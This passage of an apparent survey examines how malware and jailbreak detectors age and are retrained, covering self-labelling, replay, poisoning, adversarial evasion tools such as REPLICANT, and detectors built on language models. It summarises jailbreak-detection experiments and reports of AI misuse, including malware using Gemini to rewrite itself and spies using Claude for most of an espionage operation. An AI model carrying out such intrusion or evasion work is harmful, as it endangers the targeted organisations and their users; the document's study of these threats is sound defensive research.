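| One week, 0.3% | 4.5 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| One week, 1% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.2 |

When the detector started with a month of human labels, retraining it on its own labels worked as well as retraining it on true ones. With only a week of human labels, its own labels were much less useful, and at a false positive rate of 1% they made it slightly worse than a detector that was never updated. Retraining less often also reduced the benefit. With one week of initial labels and a false positive rate of 0.3%, a detector that retrained on its own labels every two months missed 4.5% of jailbreaks, the same as one that was never updated.

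Piet and colleagues attribute the success to slow drift. The detector was usually right about each week's new jailbreaks, so it added few wrong labels to its training data. This is like starting the simplified malware example with a detector that recognises at least 70 of the 100 apps.

The way they built the data set also made this easier. They sampled 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks from just 76 originals on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. They weighted half of the sampling by the number of votes and half by how fast that number was growing. Each original therefore appears about 40 times on average, each time with a different harmful request. Once the detector recognises an original, it can easily find later copies, which reinforce what it has learned. The harmless queries came from a different source, so the detector may also have learned differences between the sources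 that would not help it in real use.

To save computing time, Piet and colleagues also tried retraining only on the examples the detector was least certain about. With a month of initial labels and a false positive rate of 1%, using the most uncertain half raised the share of jailbreaks missed from 0.2% to 2.2%, slightly more than without updates. Uncertain examples are useful in active learning because people correct the model's answers, but a model that labels its own examples is most likely to get the uncertain ones wrong.

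The detector also failed on jailbreaks unlike any in its training data, catching only 9% of one machine-generated kind and 12% of another. For such cases, Piet and colleagues developed a separate check that tests whether a suspicious text also makes a chatbot answer other harmful requests. It caught 40% of the first kind and 59% of the second. On the main data set, it was less accurate than the retrained detector, so it may be most useful for finding new kinds of attack that people can then label.

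### Remembering old families

Most of these systems keep their old training examples. That becomes expensive for an antivirus company, which may receive hundreds of thousands of new files a day. But if a neural network trains only on recent files, learning to recognise new malware families can damage its ability to recognise old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Forgetting matters because old malware families can return. The window formula does not account for this, because in it examples can only become less useful with age. A three-month window contains no examples of a family that disappeared four months ago, even if that family comes back next week. The usual remedy is replay, in which the program keeps a sample of old examples in a buffer and mixes them into each round of training.

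*SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) combines replay with a small supply of labels. In the first months of data, people label only 20% of the files. The program matches each unlabelled file with a labelled one that the network represents similarly, and trains the network to represent the two identically. It also restricts how training can change the network, so that new learning interferes less with what the network has already learned. Later months start without labels. The program looks for files that its existing representations describe poorly, analysts label the most unusual ones, and training continues as before.

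The table compares this with Chen, Ding and Wagner's method on a year of Windows programs (BODMAS) and three years of Android apps (AndroZoo). Each score is the area under time of a monthly measure that combines precision and recall over all thresholds.

| Data set | Chen and colleagues' method, all labels | Chen and colleagues' method, partial labels | SEED, partial labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS | 0.795 | 0.613 | 0.810 |
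| AndroZoo | 0.879 | 0.780 | 0.855 |

Chen, Ding and Wagner's encoder needs labels to determine which apps to pull together and which to push apart, so it performs worse when most labels are missing. With partial labels, SEED came close to the fully labelled version on AndroZoo and did slightly better on BODMAS, but on API Graph it was only about as good as Chen, Ding and Wagner's method with partial labels. Amalapuram and colleagues adapted that method to partial labels themselves, and a different adaptation might do better.

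*FARM* does a related task, sorting Windows malware into families. Its encoder places files from the same family close together. If a new file is too far from every known group, the program puts it in a buffer. Once at least ten files in the buffer form a cluster, the program adds the cluster's average position as the centre of a new family, or as an extra centre for an old family that has changed. Later files near that centre get that family's name. The program retrains the encoder only once it has about 100 files from the new family, using old and new files together.

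The researchers trained FARM on eight families and introduced eight others one at a time. After the first step, its average F1 on the new families was 0.85. The files it assigned to a new family usually belonged there, but it found only 77% of the new families' files. Retraining raised the average F1 to 0.94. Separating all eight new families at once was harder. With ten labelled examples of each, the encoder classified 77% of files correctly.

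FARM identified only 20% of files from the Vobfus family as new, probably because Vobfus often installs malware from two families already in FARM's training data, and its files resemble theirs. Retraining raised the F1 score for Vobfus from about 0.6 to 0.99. This result needs some caution, because FARM is designed to collect files for retraining automatically, using its own earlier predictions as pseudo-labels. Many of these labels may be wrong for a family that FARM often confuses with others.

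FARM's first step leaves the encoder unchanged, and the later retraining includes the original files, so severe forgetting seems unlikely. But the researchers did not measure forgetting. They also tested only malware, so the results do not show how many harmless files FARM would wrongly assign to a malware family.

### Late labels and hurried updates

The tests by Chen, Ding and Wagner assume that each month's labels are ready for the next update. A delay can be included in the window formula. If labels arrive $L$ examples late, even the newest training example is $L$ steps old, and the error becomes roughly

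$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{w}} + \Delta(w + L).$$

The best window stays the same, but a delay of $L$ examples adds $\Delta L$ to the error. In the earlier example with $\Delta = 0.0001$, a delay of 630 examples would raise $E$ from 0.19 to 0.25. Retraining more often cannot remove this extra error, because the newest examples still have no labels.

Using labels sooner risks training on wrong ones, because early antivirus verdicts can change. Amalapuram and colleagues therefore wait a fixed time before adding newly labelled files to the replay buffer. This leaves time for verdicts to be corrected, so fewer wrong labels are reused in later rounds of training.

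Labelling also takes a lot of analysts' time. Amalapuram and colleagues estimate that one analyst can review about 80 files a day, while Barbero and colleagues used the same number for a whole company. At 80 a day, one analyst would need five days to label 400 apps, the largest monthly budget that Chen, Ding and Wagner tested. Labelling all 30,533 apps in their first year of API Graph data would take 382 days, or 76 if the analyst labelled only a fifth of them, as SEED's first stage requires. The first training set can therefore take far longer to label than years of small updates, unless a team relies on antivirus verdicts to label it.

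These budgets may be too small for a large company. In the API Graph data, 50 apps were about 1% of a month's total. McAfee reported a million files a day, and labelling 1% of those would take 125 analysts. None of these experiments tested labelling at that scale.

An update can also do harm, so someone has to test it before release. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update for Falcon, its software that monitors Windows computers for attacks. It added patterns for detecting a recently observed attack technique and was not a retrained model. The update made Falcon look for a 21st input value when the program supplied only 20, and the resulting memory error crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checks had missed the fault, and the company had not tried the update on a small group of customers first. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5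 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Staff had to repair many of them by hand.

Retraining usually changes only the numbers inside a model, so it is less likely to cause a memory error. But a retrained detector could wrongly block an essential system file on every customer's computer. Jordaney's retrained version of Drebin, for example, raised far more false alarms than the old one. A company can limit such damage by releasing each update to a few computers first. Testing a routine monthly update for an extra day would reduce accuracy only slightly, since even Drebin's accuracy hardly declined in its first nine months. There is more reason to hurry when an attack is already spreading and the current detector misses it.

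## When the change is a response to the detector

A detector update can start losing value the day a company releases it, because attackers notice that it blocks their files and change the files. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that methods for handling concept drift allow for data that changes over time, but not for changes the classifier causes. Their main example was spam. Early filters worked well until spammers began adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with stray punctuation. When the filters learned to recognise these tricks, spammers invented others.

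### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi and colleagues modelled this as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter uses naive Bayes, a simple method that gives each word $x_i$ a score,

$$\ln \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i \mid \text{legitimate})},$$

and blocks a message if its total score passes a threshold. In one version of the game, the spammer gains 20 points for each message that gets through and pays 1 point for each word he adds. He looks for the cheapest change that will get a message past the filter, and makes it only if it costs less than he would gain. The costs reflect the fact that a heavily altered message may no longer sell anything.

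Suppose a message scores 5 above the threshold and each innocent word lowers its score by 2. Adding three such words brings it to 1 below the threshold. The sender loses 3 points by adding them and gains 20 in return.

The filter can use the spammer's thrift against him. He never pays for an unnecessary word, so taking out any word he added must bring the message back above the threshold. A message that scores 1 below the threshold could therefore be disguised spam. One that scores 8 below could not, because without any one of those words it would still be 6 below. For each incoming message $x'$, the filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into it:

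$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x) = x'} P(x \mid \text{spam}).$$

Here $A(x)$ is the spammer's best version of message $x$, which may be $x$ itself. The filter then classifies the message as usual, using this probability instead of the old one.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The table shows how many spam messages the filter missed when blocking a legitimate message counts as ten times as bad as letting spam through.

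| Spammer's changes | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects the changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter missed every message with added words, while the filter designed to account for them did as well as if the spammer had changed nothing. Messages with synonyms got past the ordinary filter less often, but the improved filter also corrected for them less well. The spammer's changes even reduced false alarms slightly. He would have disguised most of the spam that the filter could catch, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate.

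These results rest on the generous assumptions that each side knows the other's costs, that the spammer knows exactly how the original filter works but doesn't realise it has changed, and that nobody has tampered with the training data. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to get past it.

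When Dalvi and colleagues repeated the game for many rounds, it never stabilized. If spammers added a word in one round, the next filter treated that word as weaker evidence of legitimate mail, so they stopped using it. A round later, the word counted as good evidence again and they went back to it. With the highest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the filter's average score alternated between two values. Each new filter learned only from the latest round, which probably helped keep the cycle going. A filter that also trained on older messages, as in replay, would still have had examples of the words spammers used earlier.

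Attackers may also plan further ahead. In lecture slides on *Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013), Baqazi defines adversarial drift as changes that attackers design to escape a classifier immediately or to make it easier to escape later. To defend against such attackers, Kantchelian and colleagues recommended a separate classifier for each family of malware, so that tampering with one family's examples would not affect the other classifiers. They also wanted detectors to respond quickly when analysts correct the training data.

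### When retraining settles down

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues addressed a general form of the question of whether repeated retraining ever reaches a point where neither side has a reason to change. They call a prediction performative if using the model changes the data it is supposed to predict. This can happen without anyone being hostile, as with the sepsis alarm that leads doctors to prevent sepsis.

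Let $\theta$ stand for a model's settings, $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data after its release, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for its loss (a measure of error) on example $z$. A stable model $\theta_S$ is the best one for the data that its own release produces:

$$\theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_S)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

Retraining leaves such a model unchanged. An optimal model $\theta_O$ has the lowest loss once the reaction to each possible model is taken into account:

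$$\theta_O = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

The two can differ. Suppose a spam filter gives weight $w$ to a clue, such as the word "free", and $u$ is how useful the clue currently is. The filter's benefit from the clue is $uw - w^2/2$, where the second term is the harm from relying on it too much. For any fixed $u$, the best weight is $w = u$. But the more weight the filter gives the word, the more spammers avoid it, so that $u = 1 - \varepsilon w$. Each retraining therefore produces the weight

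$$w_{t+1} = 1 - \varepsilon w_t.$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and the first weight is 1, the next weights are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, and they converge to about 0.67, where the benefit is 0.22. A weight of 0.5 would give a higher benefit, 0.25, because more spammers would keep using the word. But ordinary retraining cannot stay at 0.5, because the clue's usefulness there is 0.75 and retraining would raise the weight to match. A defender who wants the optimal model has to anticipate the spammers' reaction and rely less on the clue than current data would justify.

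If $\varepsilon = 1$, the weight alternates between 1 and 0 forever, much like the cycle in the spam game. The swings grow if $\varepsilon > 1$.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

In the general case, $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how much a given change in the data or the model's settings can alter the loss's slope. In the example, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1.

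Security seldom meets these conditions. The loss of a typical neural network doesn't have the required curvature. A tiny change to a filter can also block a whole spam campaign and prompt the spammer to rewrite every message, and then no finite $\varepsilon$ describes the reaction. The theory also assumes that the data depend only on the current model, whereas attackers remember what worked against earlier ones. The theory explains why retraining may cycle, but doesn't guarantee that the cycling will stop.

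### Whoever supplies the examples

Retraining also lets attackers influence the detector by tampering with the examples it will learn from, which researchers call poisoning. Blaine Nelson and colleagues tested this on SpamBayes, a filter that learns from its users' mail, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter block so much legitimate mail that it became useless. The attacker's messages were correctly labeled as spam, but training on them still made the filter misclassify legitimate mail.

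Malware detectors face a similar risk because many researchers and companies train them on files from public services to which anyone can upload. A study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists poisoning open malware collections among the ways states might attack each other's defences.

A monthly update could let in tampered files, but a drift detector might send the attacker's malware to an analyst before it did any harm. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested this combination in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. They paired a neural network that classified files with one of two drift detectors, CADE or Transcendent. Each month, analysts would examine the 500 files that looked most unusual, about 8% of the Windows files and 12% of the Android apps. An attack succeeded only if the network classified a malicious file as harmless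 and the drift detector left it out of those 500.

The simulated attacker knew a tenth of the original training data. He could add harmless, correctly labelled files with a hidden pattern to the next training set, hoping the new model would take the pattern as a sign that a file was harmless. Adding more tampered files generally makes such an attack more effective against a classifier alone, but with CADE in place it could lower the attack's success rate. Yang, Lie and Papernot attribute this to CADE having to reconstruct each file's features from a compressed version. There isn't enough room near the centre of the harmless group to keep many tampered files distinct, so the network moves files with the pattern further out, where they look unusual.

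A similar limit applied when the attacker altered malware without touching the training data. Beyond a certain point, larger alterations made files more unusual by CADE's measure. Heavily altered files could still get past Transcendent because in this test, as with Drebin, it rated files far on the harmless side as typical.

The only new files in the updated training set were the attacker's, so the experiment doesn't show how much a normal month's untampered files would dilute them. The protection was also a side effect of how CADE works, and an attacker who knew about it could use fewer tampered files.

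### Does ageing make a detector easier to fool?

As a detector ages, it misses more malware even if nobody disguises the malware. It might also become easier to fool about the malware it still recognises. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) tested for this in Android apps from 2008 to 2020. The researchers trained seven kinds of model on one year's apps and tested them on later years' apps, before and after making small changes to the apps' features. They worked out the changes using a simple substitute model, then tried them on the models being tested.

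The table shows average percentages for apps run on real phones. The last column is the share of correct answers that the changes made wrong.

| Features and training data | Accuracy | Accuracy after changes | Correct answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and similar entries, one year | 86.1 | 59.6 | 18.2 |
| Permissions and similar entries, all years so far | 87.4 | 61.5 | 23.6 |
| System calls, one year | 78.2 | 77.3 | 0.2 |
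| System calls, all years so far | 69.3 | 66.6 | 2.6 |

The study emphasises that accuracy on altered apps fell further as the gap between training and testing grew, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.76. But accuracy fell in the same way for detectors that used system calls (an app's requests to the operating system), even though the changes reversed almost none of their answers, so nearly all of that decline must have been ordinary ageing. The changes did work against detectors that used permissions, but the median success rate on later years was almost the same as in the training year, with a ratio of 1.00 for real phones and 1.02 for emulators. The typical detector therefore did not become easier to fool, although those trained on the earliest years did.

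Retraining on all earlier years also gave mixed results. It slightly improved accuracy for permissions but reduced it for system calls, and in both cases the changes reversed a larger share of correct answers. The figures are not fully consistent. If a detector is right about 86.1% of apps and the changes reverse 18.2% of those answers, it should still be right about at least 70%, but the table lists 59.6%, perhaps because the columns summarise the many tests in different ways. The researchers altered lists of features rather than building modified apps, so some of the changes might be impossible in a working program.

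*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer effect of age. The REPLICANT program learns by trial and error to disguise Android malware by adding code from harmless apps, without changing the malware's own behaviour. It trains on a substitute detector. Against the real target, it gets 20 attempts per app and receives only a classification of malicious or harmless. McFadden and colleagues tested it on seven detectors and three sets of features, using malware that all the detectors recognised when undisguised.

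REPLICANT evaded the detector with 70.0% of malware apps from the year in which the detector was trained. The success rate rose to 78.7%, 89.4% and 95.4% for malware from one, two and three years later. Old detectors therefore seem to classify the newer malware they still catch with less confidence, so a smaller change to an app is enough to evade them.

In the main tests, which used malware from the year after training, REPLICANT succeeded with 78.8% of apps and the best earlier method with 65.2%. A version that chose its changes at random still succeeded with 59.4%, so the detectors are fragile enough that an attacker often doesn't need to choose changes cleverly.

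### Keeping up with drift and resisting disguise

A defender can harden a detector by training it on disguised malware, a method called adversarial training. McFadden and colleagues did this in 15 rounds. In each round they trained a new version of REPLICANT against the detector, collected the disguises that worked, and retrained the detector with them included. This reduced REPLICANT's success rate to 9.9%, even when REPLICANT had access to the detector's internal scores. Hardening made the detectors somewhat worse on ordinary apps at first, lowering their average F1 in the first month from 0.80 to 0.75.

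They then followed the detectors for three years with and without active learning, in which people labelled 400 uncertain apps a month. The table gives the area under time for F1, multiplied by 100 and averaged over detectors trained on 2021 data and on 2022 data. The last two columns apply the same measure to the percentage of malware that REPLICANT got past the detector.

| Treatment of the detector | F1 over time | Evasion, attacker sees scores | Evasion, attacker sees verdicts only |
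|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 26.7 | 99.9 | 93.9 |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2 | 88.5 |
| Hardened once | 29.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Hardened once, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Hardened again at every update | 49.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Active learning nearly doubled F1 but hardly hindered the attacker, whereas hardening stopped almost every disguise but barely improved F1. A detector can have a very low evasion rate and still miss most new malware, because the evasion tests use only malware that it detects when undisguised.

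Active learning on a hardened detector restored most of the lost accuracy but removed some of its resistance to disguised apps. The monthly updates contained real apps and no newly disguised ones, so they did not reinforce what the model had learned about disguises. McFadden and colleagues solved this by adding one round of hardening to each monthly update, using the malware collected that month. The detector then kept nearly all of its resistance, and its F1 was almost the same as with active learning alone.

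The attackers in this table learned their methods at the start and never changed them. That explains how the evasion rate after one hardening could be 0.1% here and 9.9% when REPLICANT trained afresh against the hardened detector. The last row shows that repeated hardening preserves resistance to an attacker whose methods stay the same, but nobody tested repeated hardening for three years against an attacker who also learned new methods each month.

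In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors using only half the available code pieces. REPLICANT succeeded with 8.7% of malware when it was limited to the same half, and with 91.3% when it could use all of them. Hardening worked against the kinds of change the defender had anticipated but gave little protection against others.

In its study, CSET had already warned that a system adapted to resist one form of deception may remain open to another. It concluded that states may therefore feel pressure to break into each other's networks to learn which forms of deception to prepare for. CSET calls this forecast speculative, and the REPLICANT result supports only the first claim.

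### Are attackers changing faster?

REPLICANT is an artificial intelligence tool that changes malware in response to a detector, so such tools are possible. The public evidence on whether criminals and spies have used them to speed up their changes is mostly about individual cases.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) that it had found PROMPTFLUX, a malicious program designed to use Google's Gemini language model to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. The program was still experimental, and Google saw no sign that it could break into a victim's network or device.

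Anthropic reported a more serious case that month in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It said that spies had used its Claude models to do most of the work of an operation against about 30 organisations, and that they had relied mainly on widely available hacking tools and developed little malware of their own. An attacker can evidently work much faster without giving detectors any new kind of file to recognise.

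Official assessments have mainly been forecasts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient. The centre also expected AI to shorten the time between a software flaw's disclosure and its use in attacks, which had already fallen to days. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways AI might affect conflict in computer networks. He found no single answer to whether AI would favour attackers or defenders, and called his assessments preliminary.

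No published study appears to have measured whether malware has drifted faster since attackers gained access to capable language models. Counting new files would not be enough, because a language model that only does the same job as a packer may add many files but change little of the underlying code, as in the families that Singh and colleagues studied.

A better test would compare detectors trained before and after such models became common, with the same features and labelling rules, and check which lost accuracy faster over the same number of months. Researchers could also apply the method in *Measuring the speed of the Red Queen’s Race*, a 2018 paper, to files from both periods to estimate how quickly attackers started and retired malware campaigns. Even a clear increase in that speed would not prove that AI caused it, since new defences or a new version of Android could also prompt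 attackers to change their methods.

The long-running collections are poorly suited to such a comparison. The data in *TESSERACT* end in 2018, and the data in the 2026 study of ageing end in 2020. LAMDA continues to 2025 but has very little malware from its last two years.

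## Betting on what does not change: stable features and language models, 2020 to 2026

Spyware developers can change a program's packer, compiler and servers, but the program still has to collect someone's data and send it somewhere. A detector that responds to a program's purpose rather than these changeable details should therefore stay accurate longer and need fewer new labels.

### Grouping functions and capping weights

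Android offers many functions that do nearly the same job. If one version of a malicious app sends data through one network function and the next version uses another, a detector with a separate feature for each function treats the second version as new. APIGraph, a 2020 method that shares its name with the API Graph collection of apps, groups functions by meaning instead. *MARD* (Zeng, Xian and colleagues, 2026) lists it among several methods that turn each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar meanings get similar lists, and then cluster those lists.

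A detector can then use one feature per cluster. When a new version of Android adds a function, the program places it in the nearest cluster, and the detector applies the weight it has already learned for that cluster. This reduces the need for new labels, because the detector can account for the function before anyone has labelled an app that uses it. However, grouping loses information if a cluster mixes functions common in malware with functions that harmless apps use. The benefit may also be small where labels are plentiful, since Zhang's detector, which was retrained monthly, did equally well with an outdated list of functions.

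Researchers can also leave the features alone and change how the detector learns from them. In invariant training, they divide the training data into periods and penalise a model whose error differs between periods. If $L_e(f)$ is the error of model $f$ in period $e$, one version looks for the model that minimises

$$\operatorname{mean}_e L_e(f) + \lambda \operatorname{Var}_e L_e(f),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one clue gives the wrong answer for 10% of files in both training years, while another is wrong for 1% in the first year and 15% in the second. Ordinary training prefers the second clue, whose average error is 8%. With $\lambda = 10$, the second clue scores $0.08 + 10 \times 0.0049 = 0.129$ and the first scores 0.10, so training prefers the steady one. The method gives up some accuracy on past data in return, and it can't recognise a clue that was steady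 throughout the training years and fails afterwards.

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, did something similar for Drebin, which adds up the weights of an app's features. They fitted a straight line to each feature's monthly frequency among malicious apps. If feature $j$ has weight $w_j$ and its frequency changes by $m_j$ a month, it changes the average malware score by

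$$\delta_j = w_j m_j$$

a month. A large negative $\delta_j$ means that the feature is helping malware slip below the threshold. The web address www.google.com had a weight of −0.437, because in the training data it was a sign of a harmless app, but its frequency in malware was rising by 0.049 a month. It therefore lowered the average malware score by about 0.021 a month. A feature that responds when the user unlocks the phone did almost as much damage for the opposite reason. It had a weight of 0.803 as a sign of malware, but was disappearing from malware.

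By this measure, about 100 of 465,608 features accounted for most of the decline. Angioni and colleagues retrained the detector, limiting the size of the weights on the most unstable features. They trained it on apps from 2014, tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016, and report that it lost accuracy more slowly than ordinary Drebin. The straight lines are only a rough guide, because a feature rising 4.9 percentage points a month would go from appearing in no malicious apps to appearing in all of them within 21 months, and could then rise no further.

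### Domain names made by a formula

Computers infected with malware often need to find a server that sends them instructions. Defenders can block a fixed address, so some malware contains a domain generation algorithm, a formula that produces large numbers of web addresses. The attacker registers a few of them, and the infected computers try one after another until one replies. A detector has to distinguish these addresses from ordinary ones, sometimes using only the text of the address.

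Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) collected 149 million generated names and 49 million ordinary ones from 2017 to 2025 for *DRIFT*. The ordinary names came from lists of popular websites. The generated names came from an archive whose researchers take malware apart and run its name-generating formulas, so each has a reliable date and label.

Their detector, also called DRIFT, processes each name twice, once as single characters and once as longer pieces such as syllables and words. Before it sees any labels, it trains on three exercises with names from 2017 to 2019:

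1. The program hides 15% of the characters or pieces, and the model fills them in.
2. The program shuffles a name, and the model restores the order.
3. The model decides whether a name has been shuffled.

These exercises should teach the model how names are built in general, which may change less than the habits of one malware family. The model then learns from the labels for the same three years. The table gives the error rates, in percent, in later years for DRIFT and three other detectors trained on the same years. M-ResNet and MIT are smaller neural networks built for this task, and Llama 3 is a general language model with further training on domain names.

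| Detector | Missed, 2020 | Missed, 2023 | Missed, 2025 | False alarms, 2020 | False alarms, 2023 | False alarms, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 4.0 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 9.7 |
| M-ResNet | 4.3 | 5.2 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 10.9 |
| MIT | 7.0 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 19.1 | 19.2 | 19.3 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

DRIFT missed the fewest generated names, but M-ResNet came within half a percentage point of it without the three exercises. DRIFT's F1 over the six years was 0.965 with the exercises and 0.956 without them. Names from families absent from the training data remained much harder to detect, and DRIFT missed 14.4% of them. Llama 3's performance hardly declined over time, but it got about a fifth of the names wrong every year, so stable performance is not evidence of a good detector.

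False alarms nearly tripled for DRIFT and more than tripled for MIT, because ordinary names changed too. DRIFT classified one legitimate Chinese site, hexieshaanxi, as machine-made, probably because few of the training names followed Chinese spelling patterns. DRIFT would flag about 97,000 of every million ordinary names from 2025.

Lee and colleagues also trained the MIT detector and two others on one year of data at a time. Models trained on 2023 data started with low error rates but got much worse within one or two years, so they conclude that yearly retraining brings only a short-lived improvement. This finding depends heavily on the 2024 data. Detectors trained on data from 2017 to 2019 performed about the same between 2020 and 2023, then suddenly got worse. In 2024 the number of malware families in the data rose from 81 to 148, while the number of ordinary names collected fell to about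 2 million, from at least 14 million a year between 2018 and 2022. These changes may account for some of the sudden decline.

Stable features can also reduce how much of a model needs updating. Lee and colleagues updated only DRIFT's final layers with each new year's labels, and it had the highest F1 in every test year, ahead of three other detectors whose layers were all updated.

### Rules written by a language model

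A large language model is trained on an enormous amount of text and code. Unlike a detector that learns only from labelled files, it can use general information from that training, such as the fact that Spotify is a popular music service. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the word "Spotify" occurred in 3% of the behaviour records in one collection, and all of those records came from malware. An ordinary learning algorithm would treat the word as strong evidence of malware, but this clue would fail as soon as real Spotify users appeared.

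Saul and colleagues used a language model mainly to write detection rules. They worked with BODMAS, the collection of Windows programs from 2019 and 2020, and obtained records of what each program did in a sandbox. Asked directly whether 1,000 of these records came from malware, Google's Gemini 3 Pro caught 96.2% of the malicious programs but wrongly flagged 8.8% of the harmless ones, far too many for practical use. Rules have the advantage that researchers can test them before relying on them:

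1. Gemini studies the record of one malicious program from the first month and writes a rule for each suspicious behaviour.
2. The program tests each rule on that month's 7,006 harmless files and discards it if it matches any of them. A rule about changing the computer's proxy settings, for instance, matched 158. This and a few technical checks reduced 13,998 rules to 8,648.
3. Because many rules describe the same behaviour, the program groups them into 2,396 clusters.
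4. A new file that matches no rule counts as harmless, and one that matches more than six clusters counts as malicious. Gemini decides the cases in between from the sandbox record.

The complete system, Trident, takes a majority vote among these rules, Gemini's own verdict and boosted decision trees that use EMBER's features. The table gives average results for the months after training.

| Detector | Malware caught (%) | False positive rate (%) |
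|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 94.2 | 1.60 |
| Rules, with Gemini for uncertain cases | 93.6 | 0.24 |
| Trees alone | 93.6 | 0.10 |
| Trees, updated every month | 95.8 | 0.08 |
| Trident, never updated | 96.4 | 0.03 |

The trees' F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91 over the year, while Trident's stayed at about 0.975. Trident did slightly better than trees that received labels for 1% of each month's files. For example, the trees gave a score of only 0.36 to a program from the Fynloski family, which first appeared four months after training. Several rules matched the program because it behaved like malware from older families.

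Most of the rules' advantage over the trees came from malware families that were already in the training data, although Saul and colleagues attribute the rules' stability to their better results on new families. In the last month, the trees missed 15.3% of the malware from known families and 27.0% from new ones, while the rules, with Gemini's help, missed 3.4% and 16.8%. New families made up 15% of that month's malware, so the trees missed about 17% overall and the rules about 5%. Known families accounted for nearly nine tenths of that gap. The rules were therefore better mainly at detecting old families as their files changed, which fits the theory that malware's purpose lasts longer than its surface features.

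Behavioural data alone did not provide this stability, since three ordinary learning methods that used the same sandbox records got worse in the second half of the year. Kamol and colleagues also found that Android detectors trained on sandbox behaviour aged at least as fast as those trained on file contents. The stability may have come from how Gemini chose and worded the rules.

Trident's low false positive rate is somewhat uncertain because Saul and colleagues could get usable sandbox records for only 53% of the harmless BODMAS files, compared with 87% of the malicious ones, and the missing programs may differ from the rest. Running a file in the sandbox can also take five minutes or more. Malware that crashes or hides its behaviour in the sandbox leaves a nearly empty record, and most of the malware that the rules missed had unusually short records.

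### Agents that investigate Android apps

Zeng and colleagues went further and let language models run the investigation. Their system, also called MARD, consists of three agents, which are language models that can choose actions and use software tools.

The first agent compares an app's stated purpose with the permissions it requests, and picks out suspicious function calls. A simple tool that asks to read text messages would be suspect. The second agent uses ordinary analysis software to find out what triggers each call and where its data goes. It might discover that an app reads the phone's contacts when the phone starts, without the user doing anything, and sends them to a server. The third agent uses this evidence to decide whether the app is malicious, and gives its reasons. None of the models receives any special training on malware.

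On apps from AndroZoo, MARD's F1 stayed above 84% every year from 2017 to 2021. DroidEvolver, the detector that trains on its own labels, caught 78% of the malware in 2018 but only 8% in 2021. The malware detector by Chen, Ding and Wagner, which Zeng and colleagues call CL-Malware, had an F1 of about 90% until 2019, but its accuracy was down to 71.4% in 2021.

The results depend on the quality of the language model. On CICMalDroid, another collection of Android apps, the system had an F1 of 93.5% when Gemini 3 Pro gave the verdicts and 80.3% when the older GPT-4o did. GPT-4o caught all the malware, but a third of the apps it flagged were harmless. When GPT-5.2 gave verdicts without the second agent's evidence, precision fell from 82% to 72%.

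These scores appear to come from only 124 apps, since every accuracy that Zeng and colleagues report for MARD on CICMalDroid corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 124. If so, in their best result MARD caught 50 of 51 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 6 of 73 harmless ones. With so few apps, the 95% confidence interval for that accuracy is roughly 89% to 97%. MARD beat CL-Malware by the equivalent of two apps in one comparison and lost by two in another, where CL-Malware had trained on different data.

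An investigation costs between 7 and 10 US cents per app, which is cheap compared with an analyst's time. But at this price, investigating the million files a day that McAfee reported would cost at least $70,000 a day.

Several of the same researchers then built a system that analyzes apps as they run. *Moirae* (Zeng, Xian and colleagues, 2026) runs each app for two minutes in a simulated phone while a program presses the app's buttons. One agent examines screenshots for deceptive messages or endless advertisements, another follows how the screens change, and a third studies the calls the app makes to the operating system. A fourth combines their findings. Sending a text message is normal in a messaging app but suspicious just after a misleading pop-up. The system records when each event happens, so it can connect the two.

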